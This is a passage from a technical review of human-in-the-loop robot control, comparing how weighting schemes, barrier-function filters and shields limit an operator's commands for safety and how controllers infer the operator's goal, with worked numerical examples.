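Ahlberg and Dimarogonas, in *Human-in-the-Loop Control Synthesis for Multi-Agent Systems*, solve this without changing the formula for κ. They pair each forbidden state with the earliest time the robot can enter it, which is minute 10 in the example. They use a region's real distance only if the robot's arrival time, which is the current time plus the travel time, is later than that. Otherwise they treat the distance as infinite. If a storeroom is 2 minutes away, the robot at minute 3 would arrive at minute 5, so the storeroom has no effect on κ. At minute 9 it would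 arrive at minute 11, so κ falls as the robot approaches.

This test seems to let some bad commands through. Suppose the storeroom is 4 minutes from the dock. If the operator sends the robot to the storeroom at minute 7 and it arrives at minute 9, the command passes the test, but the robot can't reach the dock before minute 13. Ahlberg and Dimarogonas find the forbidden states by searching the product automaton backwards from its accepting states without adding up travel times, so being in the storeroom at minute 9 with the dock still unvisited doesn't count as forbidden.

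The safety lemma only concerns crossing an edge, but a robot can also miss a deadline by standing still. The paper has no new lemma for deadlines. One fix would be to compute the latest time the robot can be in each region and still reach the dock on time, and to let the machine take over before then.

Ahlberg and Dimarogonas kept the same definition a year later in *Mixed-Initiative Control Synthesis*. Neither paper's example tests this definition, because in both the hard requirement is to stay out of certain areas at all times, and only the soft requirements have deadlines.

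### What the scaling costs the operator

The weight κ depends on the robot's position, not on the direction of the operator's command. When the robot is a quarter of the way into a 1-metre buffer, the operator gets 6.5% of the commanded motion, whether steering straight away from the forbidden room or straight at it. Ahlberg and Dimarogonas set out to give the person as much control as possible, but this law limits the operator more than safety requires. Defining a set of allowed commands instead would have let the robot retreat exactly as commanded.

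With a single forbidden region nearby, the controller could scale only the part of u_h that points towards the region and pass on the rest. At the edge, the remaining part of u_h never points against u_r, so the product in the lemma stays positive and the proof still holds.

The buffer can also leave the operator with little or no control in narrow passages. Suppose the safety distance is 0.5 metres, the buffer is 1 metre wide, and a corridor runs between two forbidden rooms. If the corridor is 2 metres wide, κ is 0.5 along the centre line and lower everywhere else. If it is 1 metre wide, κ is 0 throughout and the operator's input has no effect. Yet Guo and colleagues say that one reason to have an operator is to guide the robot through difficult parts of the task.

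A designer can narrow the buffer, but the operator's influence then disappears more abruptly. The safety distance has a lower limit in practice, because the proof assumes that the controller updates κ continuously. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and updates its command every 0.2 seconds covers 20 centimetres between updates. Its safety distance has to exceed those 20 centimetres plus any error in the measured position.

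Some commands, such as picking up a parcel, can't be scaled down because the robot either carries them out or doesn't. *A ROS Package for Human-In-the-Loop Planning and Control* (Baran, Tan and colleagues, 2021) uses a different rule for such actions. The robot carries out the operator's action if that action is possible and doesn't lead to a trap state. Otherwise it carries out the machine's action.

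### Several robots and people walking about

Yu, Fedeli and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Reactive and human-in-the-loop planning and control*, extend the law to teams of robots among moving obstacles. They compute one weight from the distance to the nearest obstacle and another from the distance to the nearest trap state, and set κ to a weighted average of the two:

κ = G · κ_obstacle + (1 − G) · κ_trap

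The designer picks G between 0 and 1 to trade one concern against the other. (The printed formula has the trap distance in one place where the obstacle weight needs the obstacle distance, presumably a slip.)

The lemma no longer holds once the two weights are averaged. Suppose G is 0.5 and the robot is at the safety distance from a person but far from any trap state. κ_obstacle is then 0 and κ_trap is 1, so κ is 0.5. If the machine backs away at 0.1 metres per second and the operator pushes forward at 0.35, the robot's top speed in the experiments, the robot moves towards the person at 0.075 metres per second. Multiplying the two weights, or taking the smaller one, would bring κ to 0 whenever either danger is close.

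In the experiment, three robots patrolled a floor of 5 by 6 metres. After a minute, a person took control of one with a joystick, walked among the robots and tried to steer the controlled robot into their own path. The robot avoided the collision. However, the machine's command came from a predictive controller that also steered around obstacles, so the run doesn't show how much κ contributed.

*Enhancing Precision Agriculture Through Human-in-the-Loop Planning and Control* (Deka, Phodapol and colleagues, 2024) still used the law a year later. Its field trials, with two robots in an Italian vineyard, covered planning and replanning around a person. The researchers tested the operator's override only in simulation, with two instances of operator input.

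### Robots that cannot stop at once

Guo and colleagues say their scheme extends easily to robots with other dynamics, but they don't prove it. Baran and colleagues are more careful, stating the guarantee only for single integrators and saying that each type of system needs its own measure of distance to the trap states.

Ahlberg and Dimarogonas simulate robots whose velocity is the command plus a drift that depends on position. They design u_r so that, at every edge of the current region except the planned exit, the robot's actual velocity points back inside. When κ is 0, this keeps the robot from drifting across a forbidden edge, so their choice of u_r serves the same purpose as the lemma's second assumption.

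Inertia is harder to deal with. If the command sets the acceleration, a κ of 0 removes the operator's input but doesn't stop the robot. Suppose the robot reaches the safety distance, half a metre from the forbidden room, at 1 metre per second, and can brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it enters the room at about 0.7 metres per second. A safety distance as long as the braking distance at top speed would prevent this, but it would also cut off the operator's input when the robot is moving slowly.

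A better repair takes speed into account. A control barrier function is a function of the state whose required rate of change keeps the machine inside a safe set. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* applies one to robots steered by acceleration, with the 2026 paper weighting both the clearance and the rate of approach. For a robot at distance d from a wall and approaching it at speed v, a condition of this type limits the acceleration a towards the wall:

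a ≤ k₁d − k₂v

With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, in metres and seconds, a robot 1 metre from the wall and approaching at 1 metre per second must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder. At a quarter of that speed, it may still accelerate. If it is moving away, the limit is looser still, so the condition doesn't weaken a command to retreat. The robot stays out of the wall if its initial speed is no greater than its distance in these units and its brakes are strong enough. In the haptic system itself, however, the corrected command only produces a force on the operator's hand. The robot still receives the operator's own command, so the guarantee does not apply.

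*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) keeps the sum of the two commands but drops κ. The operator's command enters at full strength, and the automation has to choose its own command so that the sum is safe. To do this, the method relies on assumptions that the proof of Guo and colleagues did not need. It models the operator as a dynamic system with an internal state and assumes that the signal the operator is trying to follow, and some of its derivatives, are available.

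Guler and colleagues' robot-arm controller applies its barrier condition to the blended command, so it doesn't need to weaken the operator's input beforehand. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study, the barrier condition reduced the time spent violating the safety limits and increased the minimum clearance, without harming task performance. Participants found the system with the barrier condition safer and less intrusive, and preferred it to steering the arm unaided.

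## Replacing a forbidden command with the nearest allowed one

A filter changes only forbidden commands, unlike the weight κ. It usually replaces each one with the allowed command closest to the operator's.

### The filter rule

The guiding controller in the parking paper passes on any command that is allowed for at least one specification. Otherwise, it sends a nearby command from one of the allowed sets.

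Suppose the cart on the track is at x = 8.7. Bay A is already ruled out, and for bay B the cart must land in [8, 9] even if a gust pushes it 0.1 forward. The allowed commands are therefore [−0.1, 0.2]. If the operator commands 0.7, the controller sends 0.2.

If the operator keeps pushing forward with a command of 0.7, the controller sends 8.9 − x at every step, and the cart stays within 0.1 of 8.9.

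The proof of recursive feasibility holds for any replacement command from the allowed sets, so −0.1 would be just as safe as 0.2. The controller picks the nearest allowed command only to stay as close as possible to what the operator requested.

"Nearest" depends on how the designer measures distance. The parking commands are two velocities in the same unit, so ordinary distance works. But a car's steering angle and acceleration have different units, so the designer has to decide how much braking counts as equal to one degree of steering. If a driver is heading for a parked van, that decision determines whether steering a little or braking hard is the smaller correction. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja et al., 2025) makes this choice explicit with a weight matrix Q. Its controller minimises ½(u − u_h)ᵀQ(u − u_h),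 where u_h is the operator's command.

### Dividing the distance by the belief

When several goals are open, the nearest allowed command may serve a goal the operator doesn't have in mind. Gao and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the controller's belief in the goal, which it forms from the operator's earlier commands. The controller looks through every specification i and every command u allowed for it, and picks the command with the smallest value of

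‖u − u_h‖ / b(i)

where b(i) is the belief in specification i.

Suppose a vehicle must either stop short of a level crossing or clear it in one move. Commands in [−0.1, 0.2] allow it to stop in time, and commands in [0.6, 1] allow it to clear the crossing. The operator commands 0.45, which would leave the vehicle on the rails. The controller assigns a probability of 0.7 to the operator wanting to stop and 0.3 to the operator wanting to cross.

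| Goal | Nearest allowed command | Distance | Belief | Distance ÷ belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| cross | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The controller sends 0.2, although 0.6 is nearer. It would send 0.6 if its belief in stopping were below 0.625.

A small change in the command can cause a large change in the output. With these beliefs, the controller turns a command of 0.47 into 0.2 and one of 0.49 into 0.6. With a belief of 0.99 in stopping, it would turn even 0.59 into 0.2, but it would leave 0.6 unchanged because it uses the beliefs only when a command is forbidden. A correction can also determine which goal is pursued, since a vehicle that has crossed the rails can no longer stop in front of them.

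In the parking experiment, some of the driver's commands would have made both bays infeasible, and the controller corrected them. The car reached the broad bay without a collision. This was a single drive, so it shows that the rule can work on a real vehicle but not how often it picks the bay the driver wants.

### When obstacles split the safe region

A standard solver can directly find the nearest allowed command when the allowed commands form a single interval or a flat-sided region. Gaps between allowed commands make the search harder. Obstacles can create such gaps, and the solver then also has to choose on which side of each obstacle the machine should pass.

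Chaubey and colleagues find the nearest allowed command for machines with linear equations of motion. They describe each obstacle by its flat sides, so the machine is safe if it is beyond at least one of them. Each side has an inequality and a yes-or-no variable. Setting the variable to "yes" adds a huge constant to the inequality, which switches the inequality off. At least one inequality per obstacle must stay on. The result is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance over both continuous and yes-or-no variables. Ten four-sided obstacles give about a million combinations of sides, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially. However, the program covers only the next step, which keeps it small enough to solve in real time.

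Chaubey and colleagues compute a robust invariant set beforehand for each side of each obstacle, so that checking one step ahead is enough. The next state must lie in one such set per obstacle. Combining separately computed sets brings back the problem of the two lorries. A robot sliding diagonally into a corner may have enough braking force to stop short of either wall but not both. It would then be in both sets but have no allowed command left, so the method needs a check that the sets are compatible. In a test on a real robot arm with bounded disturbances, the controller always found a command and the arm hit nothing.

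### Filters built on barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command u only if

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

Here f gives the machine's rate of motion, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. The designer chooses the positive number γ. Under this condition, h can fall quickly deep inside the safe set but cannot fall at all at the edge.

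The cart moves in steps, so its condition is that h after the worst gust must be at least 1 − γ times h before, with γ at most 1. With h = 9 − x, this gives

u ≤ γ(9 − x) − 0.1

For γ = 1, the limit at x = 8.7 is again 0.2. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier. Suppose the operator holds 0.7 from x = 7 onwards in still air. The filter then sends these commands:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
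|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

With γ = 0.5, the cart slows down gently, but the filter also forbids some safe commands. At x = 8, it limits the command to 0.4, although 0.9 would be safe.

If the command u enters the equations of motion linearly, the barrier condition is linear in u. Finding the nearest allowed command is then a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. With one condition and no other limits on the command, the solution removes only the excess motion towards the edge. Suppose a robot may approach a wall at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and the operator commands 0.8 towards the wall and 0.5 along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.3 and leaves the speed along it at 0.5.

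The guarantee depends on finding a suitable h. For a robot with inertia, h must account for speed as well as distance. Chaubey and colleagues note that designers craft barrier functions by hand or learn them from data, and often add slack variables so that the program always has a solution. A slack variable lets the machine break the condition with a penalty, so the guarantee does not hold when the slack is in use.

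The value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can also serve as a barrier function. If V replaces h and γ = 1/δt, the barrier condition under the worst disturbance is the same test that Jiang and colleagues use to find the allowed commands. But V must be computed first, and that step takes the most computation.

### Why the check has to follow the blending

Suppose a robot driving towards a post must pass at least 0.5 metres to the left or right of the post's centre to avoid hitting it. The operator steers to pass 0.8 metres to the left, and the machine steers to pass 0.8 metres to the right. If the machine's share of the blend is α, the robot passes 0.8(1 − 2α) metres to the left. It hits the post for any α between about 0.19 and 0.81, so the blend is safe only if one party has more than four fifths of the control.

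Whether the average of two safe commands is also safe depends on the shape of the safe set. For the cart at x = 8.7, the set is convex, which means it contains every average of its members, so averaging two safe commands always gives a safe one. The set has a gap at the level crossing, where 0.2 and 0.6 are both allowed but their average of 0.4 leaves the vehicle on the rails.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, derives blending from a probability model, which shows what it takes for granted. Suppose the machine's good paths form a single bell curve around its favourite path u_r, with variance σ, and the shared path u should also stay close to the operator's path u_h. The most probable compromise minimises

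(u − u_h)²/γ + (u − u_r)²/σ

where a small γ (unrelated to the one in the barrier condition) ties the machine closely to the operator. The minimum is at u = (σu_h + γu_r)/(σ + γ), a weighted average of the two paths. Blending is therefore the best compromise if there is only one cluster of good paths. A post creates two clusters, and the average can fall between them.

No choice of weights helps much in that case. With similar weights, the robot collides. If the machine's weight is much larger, the machine overrides an operator who was steering safely, and if the operator's weight is much larger, the operator gets no help. Trautman proposes keeping all the machine's safe paths and picking the one that best combines its own quality with closeness to the operator's input. In the example, the robot would pass on the left. The paper contains no experiments, and a low probability of collision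 is a weaker guarantee than a hard constraint. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* adds that it is hard to predict when a blend will fail, even if no obstacle moves.

The operator's and the machine's commands each pass the safety check, so checking them separately would not catch the collision. The check has to come after the blending. It then makes the motion safe but does not restore the operator's choice. With α = 0.6, the blend passes 0.16 metres to the right of the post's centre, and the nearest safe path is 0.5 metres to the right, although the operator wanted to go left and that was also safe.

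### BarrierIK in simulation

In BarrierIK, Guler and colleagues' robot-arm controller, the operator and the machine each specify a pose for the arm's hand, and the controller blends the two. The machine's share of the blend falls as the poses move apart, so the operator has more influence when the two disagree. A solver then searches for joint angles that bring the hand close to the blended pose, a process called inverse kinematics (the "IK" in the name).

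For each obstacle, h is the smallest distance between the arm and the obstacle, minus a safety margin. The solver may change the joint angles only if every h satisfies a barrier condition. Guler and colleagues merge these conditions into one smooth function to avoid sudden switches when the nearest obstacle changes. The merged condition is at least as strict as the strictest of them, so it is slightly more cautious than necessary.

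They compared this with two other solvers, one that ignored obstacles and one that only added a penalty for coming close to them. In the first scene, the hand had to pass through four windows in a shelf-like frame, along a path that deliberately cut into the edges. In the second, three cylinders moved slowly around the arm. The averages over 40 trials include joint jerk, the rate at which the joints' acceleration changes:

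| Scene and measure | Obstacles ignored | Penalty | Barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf, collisions | 44.13 | 19.30 | 16.80 |
| Shelf, joint jerk (rad/s³) | 48.15 | 57.22 | 65.89 |
| Moving cylinders, collisions | 13.43 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| Moving cylinders, joint jerk (rad/s³) | 45.55 | 33.62 | 54.47 |

The barrier condition did not prevent collisions. Among the moving cylinders, it led to slightly more collisions than the penalty did, though the contacts were shorter and shallower. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining contacts to the solver, which uses straight-line approximations and moves the arm in discrete steps. The barrier condition also ignores the speed of the obstacles. The arm can therefore violate the condition even though the optimisation treats it as a hard constraint.

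Ten people then steered a simulated arm in virtual reality. Blending without the barrier condition tended to cause more collisions than steering without blending, which supports checking the final command. Adding the barrier condition to the blend reduced collisions, but the fewest occurred when the operator steered with the barrier condition and no blending. Guler and colleagues treat these differences as trends because there were so few participants.

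### Shields as winning strategies

A shield filters commands for a machine with finitely many states and actions. Engineers compute it by treating control as a game in which the environment chooses events, such as an alarm or a gust, and the system chooses actions. The system wins if the machine never enters an unsafe state.

The algorithm finds the winning states by running the recursion for the largest robust invariant set on a graph. In each winning state, the shield allows every action that is sure to keep the machine in a winning state. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call this the maximally permissive winning strategy, and it makes the shield least restrictive.

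Choosing a replacement is harder for waypoints on a map than for the cart, because there is no obvious way to measure how close two waypoints are as commands. If the actions are numbers, a shield can pick the nearest safe one. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) does this with a version of LTL whose propositions can compare numbers. In the paper's example, an input x below 10 requires the next output y to be above 9, and an input of at least 10 requires the current output to be at most x. Suppose x goes from 5 to 10 and the controller proposes y = 11. The previous input requires y to be above 9 and the current one requires it to be at most 10, so the shield sends 10, the only whole number that satisfies both.

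Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a shield that follows a single winning strategy. It takes less time to compute than a shield based on all the winning moves but, unlike that shield, it replaces some safe outputs merely because they depart from its strategy.

### The drone in the restricted zone

Some shields measure deviation in time instead of distance. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) introduced k-stabilizing shields, which may depart from the original commands for at most k consecutive steps after a forbidden command. For some specifications, no such shield exists for any finite k.

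*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) reports such a case in a drone mission. A human operator gives orders, a planner turns them into waypoints, and a shield checks each waypoint before it reaches the autopilot. The drone may fly only between directly connected waypoints and must leave a restricted zone within two steps.

The operator orders the drone to watch a location in the zone and stay there. The drone then falls behind its orders as follows:

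1. The drone reaches waypoint 12, and the planner tells it to stay. That would break the two-step rule, so the shield sends it to waypoint 15.
2. The operator orders it to waypoint 13. The planner still calculates from 12, which connects directly to 13, but 15 does not. The shield sends the drone to 14.
3. The operator orders it back to 12. The planner now calculates from 13, but the drone is at 14, which has no direct connection to 12. The shield sends it back to 15.

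This can go on forever after a single forbidden command, so no k-stabilizing shield exists.

Humphrey and colleagues propose admissible shields. If the shield can guarantee a return to the operator's plan within some number of moves, it returns in the fewest possible. Otherwise, it chooses the deviation that would end soonest if the operator's next commands helped. For example, if the drone is at location 14 but the planner calculates from location 13, an order to wait at 13 lets the drone catch up. The safety rules hold whatever the operator does, and only the return to the plan depends on cooperation. It seems reasonable to expect cooperation from an operator who doesn't want to resist the shield, but this puts no limit on how long the deviation lasts.

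Admissible shields also handle further forbidden commands during the recovery. After a second forbidden command, a k-stabilizing shield still enforces the specification but is no longer designed to keep its deviations small.

To compute an admissible shield, the algorithm has to allow for what the operator may have meant. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the construction. After a forbidden command, an automaton tracks in parallel every state that an allowed command could have led to. The algorithm then solves a safety game to rule out unsafe replacements, and a second game to look for replacements that end each recovery. In the second game, it starts by assuming that future commands will be as unhelpful as possible and, where no strategy wins, assumes helpful ones instead. Because the automaton tracks sets of states, the number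 of game states can grow exponentially. The bound given by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues is 41,160 game states for a specification automaton with 10 states and about 84 million for one with 20.

The drone falls behind because the planner calculates from the last waypoint it ordered, not from the drone's actual position. The parking controller measures the car's position at every step and checks the next command from there, so the car has no earlier plan to fall behind. Giving the planner the drone's position would end this particular deviation too.

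### Shields for machines with inertia

A shield that uses only the machine's position treats a car parked 1 metre from a wall the same as one speeding towards the wall from that distance, even though the speeding car can no longer avoid hitting it. Cano and colleagues therefore add limits on speed, acceleration and jerk to the specification.

With one time unit per step, speed is the difference between the last two positions, and acceleration is the difference between the last two speeds. Suppose a wall stands at position 10 and a car can change its speed by at most 1 per step. If the car has just moved from 6 to 7, its speed is 1 and it can stop at 7. If it has just moved from 4 to 7, its speed is 3, so it must move at least 2 on the next step and at least 1 on the step after, which takes it into the wall. The shield therefore needs the previous position as well as the current one.

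Cano and colleagues prove that a shield for a limit of order k (1 for speed, 2 for acceleration, 3 for jerk) needs to store at most k positions, including the current one, and that some games require all k. The number of possible histories grows quickly with k, so they solve the game for the lowest-order limit first and discard losing histories before adding the next limit.

On a 40 by 40 grid with limits up to jerk, the standard method took 39.7 seconds on a laptop and the step-by-step method took 1.37 seconds. On a 540 by 120 grid with limits up to the fourth order, the step-by-step method took 24.3 seconds, while the standard method exceeded the 60-second time limit. Discarding histories helps only if the lower limits rule out many of them. In another test on a grid of that size, they ruled out almost none, and every method exceeded the time limit.

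In simulated drives towards a wall and around an obstacle, shields with higher-order limits kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns but also made it slower. The driver was also simulated and chose from a list of allowed actions, so the tests don't show how it feels to a person when such a shield replaces their command.

### Smoothness, foresight and restrictiveness

These filters differ in how far they look ahead, how suddenly they intervene and which safe commands they forbid:

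| Method | Foresight | Intervention near a limit | Safe commands it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest command in an exact allowed set | unlimited, from sets computed beforehand | can be abrupt | none, for a single specification |
| Barrier function | whatever the designer built into h | gradual if γ is small | more as γ shrinks |
| Shield | unlimited, within the finite model | jumps from one action to another | those that look unsafe only because the grid is coarse |

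Whether a filter can maintain its safety guarantee depends largely on how far ahead it checks. BarrierIK's condition covers only the next small movement of the joints. Predictive filters plan several steps ahead at run time, up to their planning horizon. Chaubey and colleagues note that a longer horizon requires more computation and that, unless the plan ends in an invariant set, the designer has to choose the horizon carefully to ensure that a safe command is always available.

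Smoother corrections usually leave the operator less freedom. A filter that forbids only what it must has to wait until the last safe moment, when a large correction is needed. A barrier function with a small γ spreads the correction over several steps by forbidding some safe commands early on. The motion isn't smooth by every measure, though, as BarrierIK's joints moved more jerkily than those of the solver that used only a penalty.

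Cano and colleagues include smoothness in the specification. If the rules set a jerk limit, the shield starts braking early enough to stay within it and still forbids only what the rules require. The designer has to decide how much jerk is acceptable, and a strict limit can rule out an emergency stop that would otherwise be safe.

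## Inferring which goal the operator has in mind

The guiding controller has to infer which bay the driver wants so that it can aim its corrections there. It can use only the driver's commands and the car's movements, and the schemes from 2018 and 2020 use them differently. Two of the schemes maintain a belief about the goal during the drive, while the other two change the machine's own plan after the operator has intervened.

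### Weighting goals by the size of their allowed sets

Gao and colleagues keep a belief b(i) for each specification i and update it after every command:

new b(i) = o(i) · b(i) · (vol(i) + c) / (sum of the same product over all specifications)

Here o(i) is 1 if the operator's command lies in the allowed set for specification i, and 0 otherwise. The size of that set is vol(i), which is a length for the cart and an area for the parking car, and c is a small positive constant. A goal's probability drops to zero if the command lies outside its allowed set. The remaining goals share the probability in proportion to each one's previous probability times the size of its set.

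Suppose the cart is at x = 4.6, inside bay A, the two beliefs are equal, and the operator commands 0.25. The allowed commands are [−0.1, 0.3] for bay A and [−0.1, 1] for bay B, so 0.25 is allowed for both. The sets have lengths 0.4 and 1.1. If c is negligible, the new belief in bay A is 0.4/(0.4 + 1.1), or about 0.27.

Gao and colleagues describe the update as Bayesian. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in a goal by the probability that an operator with that goal would give the observed command. In the simplest model, the operator picks uniformly from the goal's allowed set. The probability density of any one command is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 for bay A and 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 for bay B, and the belief in bay A rises to about 0.73.

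The two calculations disagree because the first multiplies by the size of the set and the second divides by it. Gao and colleagues argue that a larger set makes a task easier to complete, so the operator is more likely to choose it. That could be a sensible assumption about which goal people pick before they set off, but the command is a different kind of evidence. An operator heading for bay B can give any command up to 1, so 0.25 would be oddly slow, whereas one who wants to stay in bay A has to keep below 0.3. If the set sizes were used only once, to set the initial belief, and the uniform model were used to interpret the command, the two effects would cancel and leave the probability of bay A at 0.5.

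The formula instead applies the sizes again at every step. Suppose the operator has parked in bay A and commands 0 five times in still air. Each update multiplies the odds against bay A by 1.1/0.4 = 2.75. After five steps, the belief in bay A has fallen from 0.5 to 0.006, whereas the uniform model would put it at 0.994. A larger c weakens the effect (with c = 1 the first update gives 0.40 instead of 0.27) but doesn't reverse it.

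### Commands that fit one goal or none

A single command outside a goal's allowed set reduces the belief in that goal to 0. Every later update multiplies the previous belief, so it stays at 0 permanently.

At x = 4.6, a command of 0.35 exceeds bay A's limit by 0.05. The controller passes it on because bay B allows it. If no gust comes, the cart stops at 4.95, still in bay A, and a command between −0.1 and −0.05 would keep it there. But the belief in bay A is 0 for the rest of the run. Gao and colleagues want to allow for operators whose preference changes during the drive, but this update can't restore belief in a goal after excluding it.

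The lost belief affects the next correction because the controller divides by it when measuring how far away a command is. At the level crossing, commands up to 0.2 let the vehicle stop and commands of 0.6 or more let it cross. If an earlier slip has reduced the belief in stopping to 0, the controller treats every stopping command as infinitely far away. It then changes a command of 0.21 to 0.6, and the vehicle drives across the rails.

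When a command fits no goal, every o(i) is zero and the belief update becomes 0/0. The published formula has no rule for this case, even though these are the commands that need correcting. The current command can still be corrected, because the correction uses the old belief, but the next step has no belief to use. Some commands in the parking experiment fitted neither bay, so the software must have handled this case somehow.

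Even a permitted command can cause the failure. If the belief in stopping is 0 and the operator commands 0.1, the command is consistent only with stopping. The controller passes it on, and the update is again 0/0.

Both problems are easy to fix. The controller could keep its old belief whenever a command fits no goal. It could also give every feasible goal a small share of the probability at each step, say 1%, so that no belief stays at 0.

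### The beliefs during the parking experiment

In the experiment, the driver headed for the broad bay, P2. The beliefs started out equal, then swung back and forth between 1.2 and 2.6 seconds, or about seven control steps. Gao and colleagues attribute the swings to large changes in the sizes of the allowed sets. After that, the belief in P2 grew as the car passed P1.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the system updates its belief appropriately, but the evidence for this is weak. P1's allowed set eventually vanishes as the car drives past, so the formula ends up favouring P2 even if the driver wanted P1 and overshot. A drive that ended in the narrow bay would have been a harder test.

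### Picking the bay the car can reach soonest

Jiang and colleagues leave the commands out of the inference altogether. Their belief is 1 for the empty bay that the car could reach soonest and 0 for every other bay. The controller gets the times from the value functions it already has, by looking up how far back the computation had to run before the car's current state entered the set. (These times are negative, so the printed minimum would select the slowest bay. The text makes clear that the fastest is meant.)

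The operator can change this belief only by moving the cart. At x = 3, the cart needs two steps to be sure of reaching bay A and six to be sure of reaching bay B. The rule assigns bay A a belief of 1 even if the operator is driving at full speed towards bay B. It switches to bay B only once the cart is past x = 5 and bay A is infeasible.

The rule needs no record of past commands, never produces 0/0, and restores belief in a bay that had fallen to 0 as soon as that bay is the quickest to reach. But it fails when a driver passes one empty bay to get to another, because every correction then steers toward the bay the driver is passing.

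The system also uses this guess as the target for its automated driving, which it blends with the driver's commands in a proportion the driver chooses. Steering towards the nearest bay brings the car even closer to it, so the system tends to keep the same guess unless the driver turns the automation down. Jiang and colleagues offer this rule as one option among many and name a richer inference method as future work.

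### Adding the last region the operator steered into

Ahlberg and Dimarogonas consider a robot that repeats its rounds and an operator who wants it to visit several areas, each by some deadline. The robot doesn't know which areas. After each run, it finds the last moment when the operator's input wasn't zero and adds the region it was in at that moment to a list of goals, with the time it entered the region as the deadline. This assumes that the operator stops intervening once the task is complete, so reaching that region must have completed it. On the next run, the robot plans for the goals on its list, and the operator steers only to reach the others.

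The example uses a 7-by-6 grid, on which the robot moves one square per time unit. The operator wants it to visit g1 by time 3, g2 by time 5, g3 by time 15 and g4 by time 20. The robot also has its own task, which includes visiting g2, and must avoid two squares.

| Run | Last goal the operator steers into | What the robot adds to its list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g3 | g3 by time 16 |
| 2 | g4 | g4 by time 15 |
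| 3 | g1 | g1 by time 2 |
| 4 | none, no intervention | nothing |

The robot never adds g2 to the list, because its own task already takes it there. The deadlines on the list reflect how fast the operator drove, so one is too late and two are too early. On the fourth run the robot reaches g4 at time 19, which misses the estimated deadline but meets the real one. An early or late estimate has a limited effect because the robot treats the whole list as a soft requirement.

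Ahlberg and Dimarogonas show that the robot needs at most k runs to find k goals. They assume that the operator intervenes only to reach goals. If the operator's last intervention steers the robot around a wet patch of floor, the method treats the square beside the patch as a goal. The operator can't remove this goal by steering, because no input means "you needn't go there". The method also can't learn that the operator wants the robot to avoid a place, because it only adds places to visit. Their example doesn't test these cases, because its operator intervenes only to reach goals.

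### Learning the price of a soft violation

Guo and colleagues' robot learns a different kind of preference by estimating β, which sets how heavily its planner penalizes violations of the soft part of the task.

Suppose a short route costs 60 and breaks the soft task once, and a long route costs 80 and doesn't break it. With β = 30, the planner compares 90 for the short route with 80 for the long one and takes the long route. An operator who drives the robot along the short route shows that β should be below 20.

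Recovering a cost from observed behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm of Guo and colleagues repeats three steps:

1. It finds the cheapest route between the same two endpoints under the current β, with a discount of one unit for every step that isn't on the operator's route.
2. It lowers β if the operator's route breaks the soft task more often than this one, and tends to raise β if it does so less often.
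3. It stops when β changes by less than a chosen threshold.

The discount means that the operator's route has to win by a margin, which narrows down the many values of β that would explain it. If the long route has eight steps that the short one lacks, its cost drops from 80 to 72, and β has to fall below 12. (One sentence in the paper discounts the steps on the operator's route instead, which would defeat the purpose.)

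Each update also shrinks β by a small fraction of its current value. In this example, every β from 0 to 12 is consistent with the short route, so the shrinkage would move β towards 0 if the algorithm never stopped. The final value therefore depends on the step size and the threshold as well as on the operator. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the learned β can differ from the one the operator prefers, even if both lead to the same route.

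In the office simulation, β started at 30 and the robot made a long detour to avoid corridor c4. After the operator drove it through c4, β fell to 16.35 in 20 iterations, so the robot would break the soft task for a smaller reduction in distance. In a second simulation, the operator drove to a room that only the soft task required, and β rose from 0 to 11.3 in 12 iterations.

In a test on a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the operator spent 78 seconds driving the robot to room r2 and back. β then rose from 0 to 1.58 in 15 iterations. The soft task was to visit r2 and r3 regularly, and the robot's new plan included both rooms. This generalisation is useful if the operator cares about the whole soft task, but an operator who wanted only r2 could not have shown that, because the single number β weights every violation.

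The learning is fast enough to use between tasks but not to correct a command. In a test with a preferred value of 15, the algorithm returned 13.4 in 3.8 seconds on a product automaton of size 25, and 16.5 in 150.8 seconds on one of size 100. Testing a list of guessed values took 2,203.5 seconds on the larger automaton.

### Operators who are roughly rational

Research on shared autonomy outside temporal logic has a standard way to infer goals. It assumes that the operator usually gives commands that serve the goal, and that bad commands are rarer the worse they are. *Legible Shared Autonomy* is a recent example. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the probability of a command u, from state x and with goal g, as

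P(u | x, g) = exp(r · reward(u, x, g)) / Z(x, g)

The reward is the progress towards the goal minus a penalty for effort. The positive number r sets how rational the operator is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then multiplies the old belief in each goal by this probability.

For the cart at x = 4.6, let the reward be the progress towards the centre of the bay, with no charge for effort, and let r be 5. If the two beliefs start out equal, the odds of bay A against bay B after a command u are exp(5 · (0.9 − 2u)) to 1:

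| Command | Belief in bay A, size weighting | Belief in bay A, roughly rational operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.004 |

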